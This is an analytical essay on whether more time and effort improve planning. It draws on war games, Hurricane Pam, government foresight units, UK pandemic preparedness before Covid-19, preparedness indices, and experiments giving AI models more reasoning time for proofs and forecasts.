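Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the Red forces. He knew he couldn't match Blue's technology, so he used couriers instead of radios and attacked suddenly with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, he sank much of Blue's fleet. The controllers restored the ships and then restricted what Red could do. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained free play to make sure Blue won.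 Even then, Blue did not achieve some of its goals.

Restoring the ships was sensible, since thousands of troops still had training to do. The rules had also placed Blue's fleet close to the shore, where a real commander might have refused to put it, so Red succeeded partly because of how the exercise was set up. But because of the restrictions on Red, Blue's later victory provided almost no evidence for the new methods. The command could have recorded the first attack as a test result and treated the rest as training.

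The United States invaded Iraq the following March, but that war can't settle the argument. The fighting was mostly on land, so it didn't test whether Blue's ships could survive an attack like Van Riper's.

The Hurricane Pam exercise had a much clearer sequel. In July 2004, federal, state and local officials met in Louisiana to plan for a fictional hurricane that flooded New Orleans. As in most pandemic exercises, nobody needed to play the opponent, because a storm doesn't react to planners' decisions. The useful interaction was among the agencies, which had to find out whose boats, buses and shelters the others were counting on.

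The exercise showed that a severe storm would leave many people stranded and overwhelm local services. Officials drafted plans for rescue, shelter and medical care, but a lack of money delayed the follow-up workshops. The transport plans were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. Thousands of people without cars stayed in the city, and many waited days for buses.

Pam's predictions were only partly accurate. Its planners estimated more than 60,000 deaths, far more than Katrina caused. They also assumed that water would flow over the levees, but many of the floodwalls broke during Katrina. Officials could still see that people without cars would need transport, even though the death estimate was wrong. State officials said the draft plans helped with rescues, so the exercise wasn't wasted. Spending more time finishing those plans might well have helped more than running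 a larger exercise.

### When repeated games help

Repeating a game can expose flaws that a single play misses. If a plan fails in 30 per cent of plays, ten independent plays have a 97 per cent chance of exposing the problem at least once. Returns diminish here too, since the second play adds 21 percentage points to the chance of seeing a failure and the tenth adds only about 1. A rarer flaw would take many more plays to find. If the game's rules are flawed, repetition may only make everyone more confident in the wrong result.

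Games can also give people a shared understanding of a problem, which helps most if those people later make the decisions. The interwar navy games and the Sigma games both ran repeatedly. Officers who played as students at the Naval War College carried what they had learned into command years later, but the officials who found the Sigma results convincing couldn't persuade their more powerful colleagues. A reply to Wong and Heath in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, argues that even a rigorous game achieves little without sponsors who understand its purpose and people who continue the research afterwards.

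This explanation fits the Vietnam and Katrina cases fairly well, but these five stories, like Shell's, are famous partly because of how they ended. If officials ignored warnings from 100 games and 20 of the warnings came true, historians would mostly write about those 20, even though the officials had been right to ignore the other 80.

To calculate a success rate, researchers would need a complete list of games, including those that reassured their sponsors, and a record of each game's findings made before anyone knew what would happen. Many games remain secret, and sponsors have little reason to publish the ones that went wrong.

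*Professional wargaming* (Curry, 2020) comes closer than the famous cases to showing how often war games mislead people. Drawing on ten years of research into the history of war games, Curry examined a sample of declassified games, from British army rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors in them. Curry infers that current games contain errors too. Because this is only a sample of the games that governments have released, it can't establish a rate, but it does suggest that errors are common even in professional work.

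Some errors come from the figures designers put into the rules. A sniper who hits 95 per cent of targets on a firing range may hit only about 1 per cent in battle. If designers use the firing-range figure, players will learn to rely on snipers who would rarely hit their targets in battle. Curry nevertheless considers games invaluable and thinks studying past errors could improve them.

### Prediction or preparation

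*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports the working definition used by a group of experienced practitioners who met that year to discuss what makes a war game valid. The sponsor's aims must suit a game, the players must follow the design, the report must be honest and complete, and the sponsor must accept the game as valid. The last condition is strange because it would let a sponsor make an accurate game invalid just by rejecting it, as LeMay could have done with Sigma.

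The group was especially worried about games that look valid but mislead the people who rely on them. It noted that nearly all cases of scientific fraud share three conditions: the people responsible think they already know the answer, they face career pressure, and nobody expects to repeat their experiments exactly. All three are common in wargaming. Downes-Martin and colleagues add that these conditions don't prove cheating, and that some people distort games because they sincerely believe they are right.

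The group's remedies would have helped in several of the famous cases. It recommends that Blue be able to lose, that independent reviewers examine the assumptions, umpiring and analysis, and that sponsors play Red but never play Blue or umpire. Ugaki broke the rule against umpiring by running a game about his own fleet's plan. The group also advises designers to respect a sponsor's preconceptions as far as they can, so that the sponsor will accept surprising results, but not to let those preconceptions control the game. That will often be difficult, since the preconceptions may be what the game needs to test.

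Perla and McGrady argue in *Why Wargaming Works* that a successful game depends on something less tangible than facts or models, and that it can better prepare its players to make decisions when they face real challenges. On this view, Pam's wrong estimate of deaths matters much less than whether officials learned to work together. Nimitz, too, could benefit from many imagined wars with Japan even though none matched the real one.

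This defence is reasonable, but games still need to be accurate. Players can remember a dramatic defeat for years, and if bad rules caused it, they may prepare for the wrong danger. The claim that games improve later decisions also needs its own evidence. The Naval War College tested what students learned in a course, and Nimitz gave his opinion of a war his side had won. Neither compared the later decisions of similar commanders who did and didn't play.

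A game would help the water board most where its plan depends on other people's choices. In half a day, the board might discover that the neighbouring region could withhold its water in a drought. It could then negotiate a guaranteed minimum supply before paying for the pipeline. The board should not use the game to estimate how likely the region is to withhold water, and it would learn very little about rainfall in 2070 by playing the same game for six months.

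## Government foresight units and national preparedness plans

Many governments have foresight units, which are permanent offices for strategic foresight, the organised work of exploring possible futures and feeding the results into policy. Their staff look for early signs of change, study how trends affect each other, describe several contrasting futures and work out what each would mean for current policy. This work affects the country only if someone with power over a law, a budget or a public service acts differently because of it.

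Havas, Schartinger and Weber (2010), in *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making*, distinguish three ways a foresight unit can influence policy. It can inform ministers, usually with a report. It can advise a ministry by helping it turn general findings into its own policy. It can also bring officials, companies and researchers together until they share a view of the future, after which they may coordinate without further instructions. For example, a unit working on drought might send a minister a report on rainfall, help officials draft a reservoir programme, or get utilities and farmers to agree on who would use less water in a dry year.

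### Singapore, Finland and the United Kingdom

Singapore set up two foresight units in 2010, according to *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a School of International Futures study of eight countries. The Centre for Strategic Futures produces research, tools and training, and runs a network of foresight staff from different parts of government. The Strategic Foresight Unit, in the Ministry of Finance, works to get long-range thinking into ministries' budgets. One Singaporean interviewee attributed the country's foresight work to its vulnerability, saying "we have to know what is coming before it is too late".

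The School also points out that Singapore recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other countries. This is weak evidence that foresight helped. Neither unit existed when the crisis began. Singapore had done similar work for years, but its large financial reserves and an economy that could rebound with world trade could also explain the recovery.

Finland divides foresight work between government and parliament. Parliament has had a 17-member Committee for the Future since 1993. The government publishes a report on the future once each term, and the committee replies to it. A foresight unit in the Prime Minister's Office gives ministries tools and training, and each ministry writes its own outlook report every four years. Sitra, a public fund, does separate research on the future. It answers to parliament, so a new government can't easily end that research.

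A country can have a lot of foresight capacity and make little use of it, as Finland appears to. Experts writing for SGI, an international comparison of how well governments work, gave Finland 9 out of 10 for its capacity for foresight, but they found the foresight unit's effect on ministries unclear and its contact with them sporadic. They also thought government plans usually followed a single path instead of allowing for several futures. To save money, the government had cut a research programme linked directly to its policy plans.

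In the United Kingdom, the Government Office for Science runs projects on particular subjects and tries to teach other departments to do foresight. OECD's *Building Anticipatory Capacity with Strategic Foresight in Government* describes the office's obesity project, which looked 40 years ahead. Staff tested 17 policies against four scenarios and found that some existing options were not robust. After such a project, the office depends largely on whether the responsible department wants to use the results. By contrast, Singapore's finance unit can raise long-range questions when ministries ask for money, and Finland's committee can raise them in parliament.

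The School found no definitive recipe among its eight countries. It had chosen them partly because their foresight work already seemed influential, so it had few failures for comparison and could hardly have found such a recipe.

### What the evaluations measured

A blog post from the University of Southampton describes a conference at which someone asked why governments had not built foresight into policymaking after 30 years. The speaker, Stephen Boucher, replied that showing impact is hard. Evaluators of foresight programmes agree with him.

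Havas and colleagues could find only four national programmes with published evaluations they could use. All four dealt mainly with science, technology and innovation.

| Programme | Year of evaluation | Clearest effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1997–2001 | 2004 | Later government strategies reused its findings, sometimes word for word | Ministries carried out few of its recommendations |
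| Malta, 2002–04 | 2005 | The government launched an updated research and innovation strategy | Evaluators relied heavily on goals the programme had set itself |
| Sweden, 2002–04 | 2005 | Participants learned a lot and made new contacts | There was little sign of influence on political decisions |
| United Kingdom, from 2002 | 2006 | A project on flooding informed the responsible ministry's long-term strategy | Other projects had little or delayed influence |

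Nearly everyone who took part in Sweden's programme enjoyed it, and some thought their new contacts would help their careers. Yet its most obvious result was a series of meetings at which young people debated the future. In Hungary, 62 participants replied to the evaluators' survey. They thought the programme had encouraged longer-term thinking and more work across disciplines, but had done little towards one of its original aims, changing what companies or public bodies researched.

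The British flooding project is the one most likely to have changed a decision. The ministry used it, and Treasury officials stressed its contribution to the 2004 spending review, which kept flood funding at the high level set two years earlier. But the evaluators did not measure whether fewer homes flooded as a result, and in 2006 it was too early to do so.

All four evaluations share this limit. None took place more than three years after its programme ended. Even the effects that Havas and colleagues call "ultimate" are changes such as new policies, revised research agendas and more long-term thinking, not what happened to the country afterwards.

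It is also hard to tell whether a programme caused the decisions that followed it. The experts who lead foresight programmes often advise ministries anyway, so a minister who adopts one of their ideas might have heard it without the programme. The US Office of Science and Technology suggested that some or all of British foresight's successes might have happened anyway, perhaps later. Havas and colleagues reply that a vision that many people worked out together is easier to put into practice than one person's idea. That is plausible, but the four evaluations had no comparison group to test it with.

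Harper's (2013) review for the British innovation foundation Nesta, *Impact of technology foresight*, covers more countries and reaches a similar conclusion. Unlike Havas and colleagues, Harper counts better national innovation, stronger competitiveness and more innovative products as ultimate effects. These are real outcomes, but Harper found that evaluators had usually studied immediate effects, such as new networks, because they are easier to detect. Harper finds "some endorsement" for using foresight to set priorities, build shared visions and make decisions more robust. This conclusion is modest, although Harper works for Malta's science council and helped evaluate the Maltese programme.

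Japan has the longest record. Since 1971 it has run large Delphi surveys, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Harper reports that 60 to 70 per cent of the developments the experts listed have come about "in one way or another", a standard loose enough to allow a generous count, with more success in health and the environment than in transport and energy. The surveys also influenced national research plans, so some predictions may have come true because the government paid for the research. Those cases would reflect successful policy rather than foresight, and they wouldn't show that Japan chose better research than it would have without the surveys.

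South Korea went further than most countries in connecting foresight studies to decisions. A 2001 law requires the government to conduct regular technology foresight and use the results in its science policy. The government chose 90 of the 200 technologies selected in a 2008 exercise as national priorities for the following five years. A law of this kind largely solves the problem of getting officials to use a study, but it can't ensure that the 90 technologies are the right ones.

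The School of International Futures based its study on interviews, earlier publications and a workshop with more than 30 experienced practitioners. Policymakers told its researchers that they valued foresight, but linking a particular foresight project to a particular change in policy was much harder. The School thinks foresight falls short of its potential in most governments, including those that have done it for a long time. The School sells foresight services, and the Government Office for Science paid for the study, so its admission that there is little evidence of impact is more convincing than its optimism about what better systems could achieve.

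None of this shows that foresight units fail to improve results, since even an excellent unit would be hard to evaluate. But a government that wants to double its foresight budget can't learn from these evaluations what the extra money would achieve.

### Why officials leave studies unused

To influence a decision, a study has to reach officials while they can still change it. Sweden's programme produced its main report too late to influence the government's research bill. Politicians also thought the report favoured one party, and civil servants already had many similar documents to read. Another few months of research would have delayed the report further without solving either of these other problems.

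Looking further ahead makes a foresight study harder to time. Havas and colleagues suggest that people think more creatively when a study looks slightly beyond the period that concerns even strategic planners. But such a study is less likely to affect anything a minister must decide this year. The School's interviewees described short-term political pressure as much stronger than any expectation that officials consider the long term.

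Foresight staff often work apart from the people who write plans and budgets. Bert George, who led the meta-analysis of planning and performance, examined this problem in *Embedding Strategic Foresight into Strategic Planning and Management* (2025), which covers four foresight teams, in Flanders, Singapore, the European Commission and the US Government Accountability Office. He quotes a senior official who said that "everybody loves strategic foresight, and everybody hates strategic planning". Officials enjoy imagining the future, but planning is less fun because it forces them to make choices and account for them. George warns that foresight that isn't connected to planning becomes a brainstorming game, and is often the first thing cut when a government needs to save money.

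George makes 27 recommendations, such as putting foresight experts on planning teams and revisiting possible futures at each annual review. They are sensible, but they come from four existing teams, other research and George's own experience, so they are untested as a package. One recommendation is to keep the foresight team small, which suggests that George doesn't see a shortage of staff as the main problem.

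Even a timely, funded study can lose its influence after an election. The OECD found that Lithuania had no firm mechanism to make a new government consider its predecessor's long-term vision, and that agreements between parties on long-term development were often soon forgotten. The OECD singled out a childcare reform as unusual for surviving four years. Turnover within a government can matter too, as in Britain, where a change of minister may have limited the influence of a foresight project on cybercrime.

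Ambitious findings also tend to cross departmental boundaries. A study might conclude that the best protection against drought is to change how farmers use land, but the water ministry can't order that and the agriculture ministry didn't ask for the study. Havas and colleagues found this problem in Hungary and Sweden. Strong support from a senior politician can overcome the problem, but opponents may then dismiss the study as party politics. Havas and colleagues therefore recommend political support that is both "strong" and "distant", which they admit is difficult to balance.

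Some officials doubt that foresight counts as evidence. ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026) summarises an article by Laura De Vito and Gaia Taffoni, who identify four obstacles to using it as such. Foresight has no agreed standards of quality, its stories about the future don't translate directly into policies, many officials don't know how to interpret them, and taking part can require days, weeks or even years. De Vito and Taffoni recommend methods that are open to challenge, fit local needs and include a wide range of people. Consulting more people and testing findings against more futures would probably make a study more credible, but it would also take longer, and Sweden's experience suggests that the study could then come too late to influence anything.

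Suppose a foresight study changes policy only if it arrives on time, has funding, survives the next change of minister and reaches an official who wants it. If each condition has an independent 60 per cent chance of being met, the study has a 13 per cent chance of changing policy. Raising one of those chances to 90 per cent increases this to 19 per cent. A government could therefore gain more from moving a deadline than from improving research that is already good.

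### Planning for the wrong event

Pandemic planning comes closest to a real test of this kind of work, because governments wrote plans and ran exercises for years before Covid-19, and investigators could later compare them with what happened. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) drew on more than 200 witness statements and 18,000 documents and concluded that the United Kingdom had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In 2019, many people had considered it one of the best-prepared countries in the world.

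The UK government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) said in a statement on the inquiry's report that nobody had ever properly tested this strategy, and that the government neither applied nor adapted it when Covid-19 arrived.

British planners made the mistake of preparing for little besides influenza. Their concern about influenza was reasonable, because it had caused earlier pandemics and the government's 2019 risk assessment included a severe scenario with 820,000 deaths. But in 2017 and 2018 the World Health Organization listed other diseases that urgently needed more research. Both lists included the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and the 2018 list added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection. British planners had no strategy for an epidemic of that kind.

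The choice of disease affected what officials practised. None of the exercises in the four nations included mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown. Exercise Cygnus, the largest rehearsal in the years before Covid-19, began in the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic. By then the participants could only cope with the disease, so they learned nothing about how to stop it early. Running the same exercise for twice as long would not have taught them this.

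Scenario planning could have helped, and ministers knew this. In February 2017, a committee chaired by the prime minister, Theresa May, agreed that planners should describe pandemics with a range of characteristics. It also wanted them to consider keeping non-essential workers at home and taking more radical steps to slow the spread. The work plan that officials drew up two months later included none of these things.

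### Planning without acting

Planning for influenza can't fully explain the failure, because British officials had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. In February 2016, participants in Exercise Alice worked through a scenario in which three patients arrived at hospitals with MERS, followed by an outbreak of 50 cases with about 650 contacts. They discussed quarantine and asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before. They listed 12 actions for officials, including developing a test that laboratories could produce in larger numbers, preparing a briefing on South Korea, and comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody had completed the briefing or the quarantine plan when Covid-19 arrived.

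Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. More than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health services, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons took part over three days. They responded to a simulated disease that would infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise report found that the country's plans were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 detailed lessons, including that social care could not take in the patients whom hospitals planned to discharge.

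The government set up a board in March 2017 to act on the lessons, with a deadline of early 2018. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting was on 23 January 2020, when the virus was already spreading in China. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring. The exercise may have done some harm, because it led to a board that made unfinished work look as if someone was dealing with it.

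Officials had put much of this work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Hallett found that the work would have missed its deadline anyway. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, argued that the Brexit preparations had helped, because the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could later work on the Covid-19 response. He may be partly right, since staff can move to a different emergency and an influenza plan can't, but the extra staff were no substitute for a testing system or more capacity in care homes.

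Such interruptions were common. A senior official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had made the Cabinet Office change its priorities. A preparedness programme that needs several undisturbed years is therefore likely to fail. Planners would do better to choose a few actions they can finish before the next crisis, or to give the programme its own staff who cannot be moved to emergency work.

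The United States ran a comparable exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. Federal officials, 12 states and many hospitals and local agencies responded to an imagined influenza virus that travellers had brought from China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. A draft report, which The New York Times obtained the following March, described three problems that reappeared in 2020: confusion about which federal agency was in charge, too little money, and a shortage of domestic factories for masks and other medical supplies.

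Crimson Contagion is weaker evidence than Cygnus about whether governments act on what they learn, because officials finished the draft only a few months before the pandemic, which was too little time for anyone to build a mask industry. British officials had more than three years after Cygnus, and they mostly needed to finish work they had already identified, as with the evacuation plans after Hurricane Pam.

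Hallett recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge its design. But the same report found that British exercises had become "an end in themselves". Several had reached much the same conclusions since 2003, so another would have added little. Hallett's proposals for ministers to oversee the follow-up and for the government to publish the results address this problem more directly. Before Covid-19, the association that represents local councils did not know that Exercise Alice had taken place, so it could not ask why nothing had followed.

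### Acting without keeping the capacity up

Some earlier lessons did lead to action. After the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, English health officials created a programme for dangerous infections, with four centres for airborne diseases and a contact-tracing system. Hallett counts this as a success against small outbreaks. But the centres routinely had eight beds between them, and the tracing system could follow only small numbers of cases.

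Other capacity had existed but declined before 2020. Northern Ireland's chief medical officer told the inquiry that the health service there was less resilient in 2020 than in 2009. An internal email from November 2019 described the branch that handled civil emergencies as "not fit for purpose" after years of underfunding. The United States used many of the masks in its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not fully replaced them by 2020.

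Here someone did the work and a later government stopped paying for it, which is a different failure from never acting on a plan. Mild emergencies can make it more likely. The 2009 pandemic was mild, and Hallett found that it gave British governments a false sense of security. Ministers could see unused vaccines as waste, even though the stockpile would have been valuable in a worse year.

South Korea did more than the United Kingdom to keep its capacity ready. After MERS, it built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing, and it used them in January 2020. But South Korea had been through a real MERS outbreak, in which it quarantined about 17,000 people. The United Kingdom had only one confirmed case of SARS in 2003 and learned about such diseases mainly from exercises. A real outbreak is probably more effective than an exercise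 at persuading politicians to spend money, so South Korea's success is poor evidence for running more exercises.

Hallett argues that the enormous cost of Covid-19 proves that spending on preparedness is worthwhile. That may well be true, but the argument omits the years without a pandemic. Suppose a permanent testing system costs £1 billion a year and pandemics have a 2 per cent chance of starting in any year. If the system would save £100 billion in a pandemic, it saves £2 billion a year on average and is a good investment. If it would save only £30 billion, the average saving falls to £0.6 billion a year, which is less than the system costs. A government needs to make this estimate before it builds the system, and then keep paying for it through decades without a pandemic.

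### Preparedness scores and Covid-19 deaths

In October 2019, two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, and both soon had some of the highest official Covid-19 death tolls in the world.

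Early statistical studies were also discouraging. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey et al., 2020) found no useful relationship between index scores and pandemic results among mostly rich countries. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken et al., 2020) compared a wider range of countries and found that those with higher scores had more recorded cases and deaths.

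Better-prepared countries tend to be richer, so they have older populations and keep better records. Both differences can hide a real benefit. In this invented example, 5 per cent of infected people over 65 die, compared with 0.1 per cent of younger people:

| | Well-prepared country | Poorly prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Population over 65 (%) | 20 | 5 |
| Population infected (%) | 20 | 30 |
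| True deaths per 100,000 people | 216 | 104 |
| Share of deaths recorded (%) | 90 | 25 |
| Recorded deaths per 100,000 people | 194 | 26 |
| Deaths expected for its age structure if 30% were infected | 324 | 104 |
| Recorded deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| True deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.67 | 1.00 |

At any given age, people in the well-prepared country are a third less likely to die, yet its death rate appears more than seven times as high as the poorly prepared country's in official figures. After adjusting for age, the poorly prepared country still appears to do better, at 0.25 against 0.60. The benefit of preparedness appears only when researchers both adjust for age and count the deaths that officials missed.

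Ledesma and colleagues (2023) made both adjustments in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normally expected number, and compared each country's total with the number its age structure would predict. Countries with higher index scores then had lower death rates on average. This removes the main reason for thinking that preparedness made things worse. But several of the researchers had helped to produce the index, and estimates of excess deaths in countries with poor records come from statistical models instead of direct counts. Richer countries also have better hospitals and more people who can work from home, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of preparedness.

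*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), which covered 177 countries up to September 2021, also allowed for age and unrecorded infections but found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the risk of death after infection. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. Trust may have made people more willing to follow advice, though this too is only a correlation.

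The two studies measured different things, and together they support at most a modest average benefit from the capacities the index scored. They can't show what more planning would add, because the index combined plans with laboratories, hospitals, laws and political conditions. Because the index also relied on public information, a country could get credit for publishing a plan that its officials had never tested, such as the British government's 2011 strategy.

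## Tests of AI systems that are given more time to think

Researchers can give an AI model the same problem many times, each time from a fresh start, and change only how much it thinks. Differences in talent and motivation, which complicate most comparisons between people, then can't explain the results. A foresight team can't be tested this way. If it spent a month on a report and then a year on the same report, it would remember its first attempt during the second.

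Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, including its written reasoning. Researchers usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. Many models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, which affects how long they reason. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine, over many steps. An agent team is a group of agents working on one problem, often sharing what they find.

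The effort setting is a rough measure. Each company defines its own levels, as *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) points out, and the levels aren't calibrated units of computation. An agent on a higher setting may also search more, so its better results may come from better information as well as longer reasoning.

### Problems with checkable answers

Very large efforts have succeeded most clearly in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an AI system proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. A group of about 10,000 agents answered it about 88 hours after the first agents started, doing as many hours of work as one agent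 could do in a century.

OpenAI executives said the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents used about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted. The software developer Simon Willison priced those tokens at $15 million, using the public rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. The agents used about 130 billion of the tokens on Navier–Stokes, or roughly $6.5 million worth at the same rate.

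OpenAI also organised the agents' work. It asked some groups to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that they don't. Nearly 100 agents then spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, so it moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new result. Later it collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. Since OpenAI doesn't describe a comparable attempt with 1,000 agents, nobody can tell how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the way OpenAI used them.

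A computer could also check the agents' answer. OpenAI had the proof translated into Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step, and this took another 17 hours. Checking matters so much because it can pick out a rare correct answer from many wrong ones. For example, if each attempt at a problem has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts is right is over 99.99 per cent, and a perfect checker will find it.

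Suppose about 10 of 10,000 attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. It will accept about 10 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 9 per cent chance of being right. Making 100,000 attempts would produce ten times as many of each and leave that chance unchanged. Once the attempts include a right answer, only a better checker improves the chance of choosing one.

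*InfoOrgBench* (2026) found a similar difference in a test of how well agents organise scattered information. GPT-5.6 Terra attempted each task three times. The runs often included a better answer, and using the correct answers to pick the best run raised the average score by 4.5 points. Consensus and majority vote, which combined the runs without the correct answers, couldn't identify the better ones and changed the average by −0.2 and 0.5 points.

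No tool can check a strategy the way Lean checks a proof. The water board can check that a dam design will hold, but it can't check whether a reservoir is the right choice until decades after building it, and even then it won't know how the pipeline would have performed. If the board asked 10,000 agents for a plan, it would have to choose among them by judgement. Choosing from so many would leave it heavily exposed to the optimiser's curse, the tendency for the option rated best to be overrated.

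Human checking also takes time. In work presented at the Strategy Science (2026) conference, Moshe Barach and colleagues studied about 210,000 scan reports at a research hospital. AI led junior radiologists to identify more possible problems, including some they might otherwise have missed, but it also led senior radiologists to correct more of the juniors' work. A planning team that uses AI to produce more analysis could similarly find that its senior members have become the bottleneck.

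### More reasoning about the same forecast

Forecasts take longer to check than proofs but less time than strategies. *FutureEval spring results*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports the cleanest test of extra reasoning on forecasts. Metaculus ran a tournament for AI forecasters, or bots, from January to April 2026 and entered eight pairs of its own bots. Both bots in a pair used the same model and instructions, but one reasoned more.

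The bot that reasoned more did better in all eight pairs. The pairs weren't fully independent, because they answered the same questions. If they had been, this result would happen by chance about once in 256 times. The gain varied a good deal. The average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3 with GPT-5.1, and from 6.5 to 8.6 with the newer GPT-5.2. On a yes-or-no question, GPT-5.1's gain is roughly equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 64 per cent chance instead of 60.

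That test had only two levels of effort, so it couldn't show whether the gains level off. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 at all five of its effort settings. The simulation replays the news from late December 2025 to March 2026, one day at a time, while an agent searches for articles and revises its forecasts on 330 questions. Accuracy rose with effort up to the "high" setting but didn't improve further at the highest setting. The agent also used tools much more at "high", so some of the gain may have come from extra searching.

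*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* also found that gains shrank as models reasoned for longer, consistent with a logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of computation adds the same amount. If the gain from C units of computation is k ln C and each unit costs c, the best amount is k/c. A tenfold fall in the price of computation would then justify using ten times as much, even though the last unit would add very little.

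Longer reasoning helps less when the model lacks the facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions. At higher settings, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning, but its accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 improved by 3 to 5 per cent on one test when its effort rose from low to medium, but not when it rose again to high. Most models also invented just as many facts when they reasoned for longer. These models are now old, but the limit probably applies to people too. For example, a utility's planners can't estimate how much water a new factory will use if they don't know about the factory.

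A better method can partly replace effort. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's forecasts when it followed a structured procedure for breaking a question into parts with its forecasts when it searched and reasoned freely. On 90 questions from the betting site Polymarket, the procedure did better at low, medium and high effort. The gap was widest at low effort, where free reasoning became much less accurate while the structured forecasts hardly changed. At medium and high effort, the procedure also needed far fewer searches. This is one of the few experiments that vary both method and effort, though the sample is small.

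Models also divide their effort poorly. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave models a set of questions worth different numbers of points and a single token budget for all of them. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, used many tokens on the early ones and ignored how many points each was worth. When asked to plan first, they spread their effort more evenly, but still not according to point value. If a board asked a model to study 20 strategic issues, the model might therefore put the most effort into the ones listed first.

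### Better information and repeated forecasts

Goel and colleagues also measured how much GPT-5.5 gained from information. They measured accuracy as the share of questions on which the agent's top answer was right. The agent had to generate the possible answers itself, so even 25 per cent is far better than guessing.

| What the agent could use | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One search per question, the day before the answer was known | About 16 |
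| As many searches as it liked, but no articles published after the first day | 17.9 |
| As many searches as it liked, with new articles every day | 24.8 |
| As many searches as it liked, the day before the answer was known | 31.2 |

Repeated searching roughly doubled accuracy compared with a single search. More surprisingly, the agent in the third row did worse than the one in the fourth, which first saw each question the day before the answer was known. The third-row agent could revise its forecasts until that same day, so it eventually had access to the same news. It may have done worse because it stuck too closely to its earlier forecasts or never returned to some of them.

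Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast-Dojo* that research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models they tested. With the tools, the average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of the time a question was open to 0.606 in the last third. Without them it stayed flat, so the models needed new evidence to improve. Letting the models carry notes from one forecast to the next typically cut the cost of research by 24 per cent, but it improved accuracy for only six of the 12 models.

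The choice of search service seems to matter much less. Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same older model with different research methods, and the differences among the services could have been noise. But the test wasn't very sensitive, because it couldn't clearly distinguish the platform's usual news service from no research at all.

Combining several forecasts is a third way to use more computation. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), combining ten separate runs of the same question cut the average Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, or by about 9 per cent. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) describes a standard result that explains when this works. If several forecasts fᵢ have the average f̄, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

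(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The last term measures how much the forecasts disagree. Suppose two runs give an event probabilities of 60 and 80 per cent, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the combined forecast of 70 per cent has a squared error of 0.09. If both runs had given 70 per cent, combining them would not have reduced the error. A hundred runs of one model may therefore improve accuracy little if they all make the same mistake, like the game theorists whose forecasts Green pooled.

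Adding weaker forecasters to a team can worsen its performance. In the spring tournament, teams of the best two to ten bots did better than the top bot alone, but larger teams did worse. The newer *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) shows a similar pattern. The ten best bots together came within 0.26 points of a team of human experts, while all 274 bots together were 12.08 points behind.

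Agents that can see each other's forecasts may also stop disagreeing. Goel and colleagues ran three copies of one model together and showed each copy the group's average forecast. Their answers became more alike, even though the scoring rewarded each copy for adding something different, while the answers of copies that ran alone became less alike. OpenAI's decision to keep its groups of agents separate at first may have mattered because it kept their answers from converging in this way.

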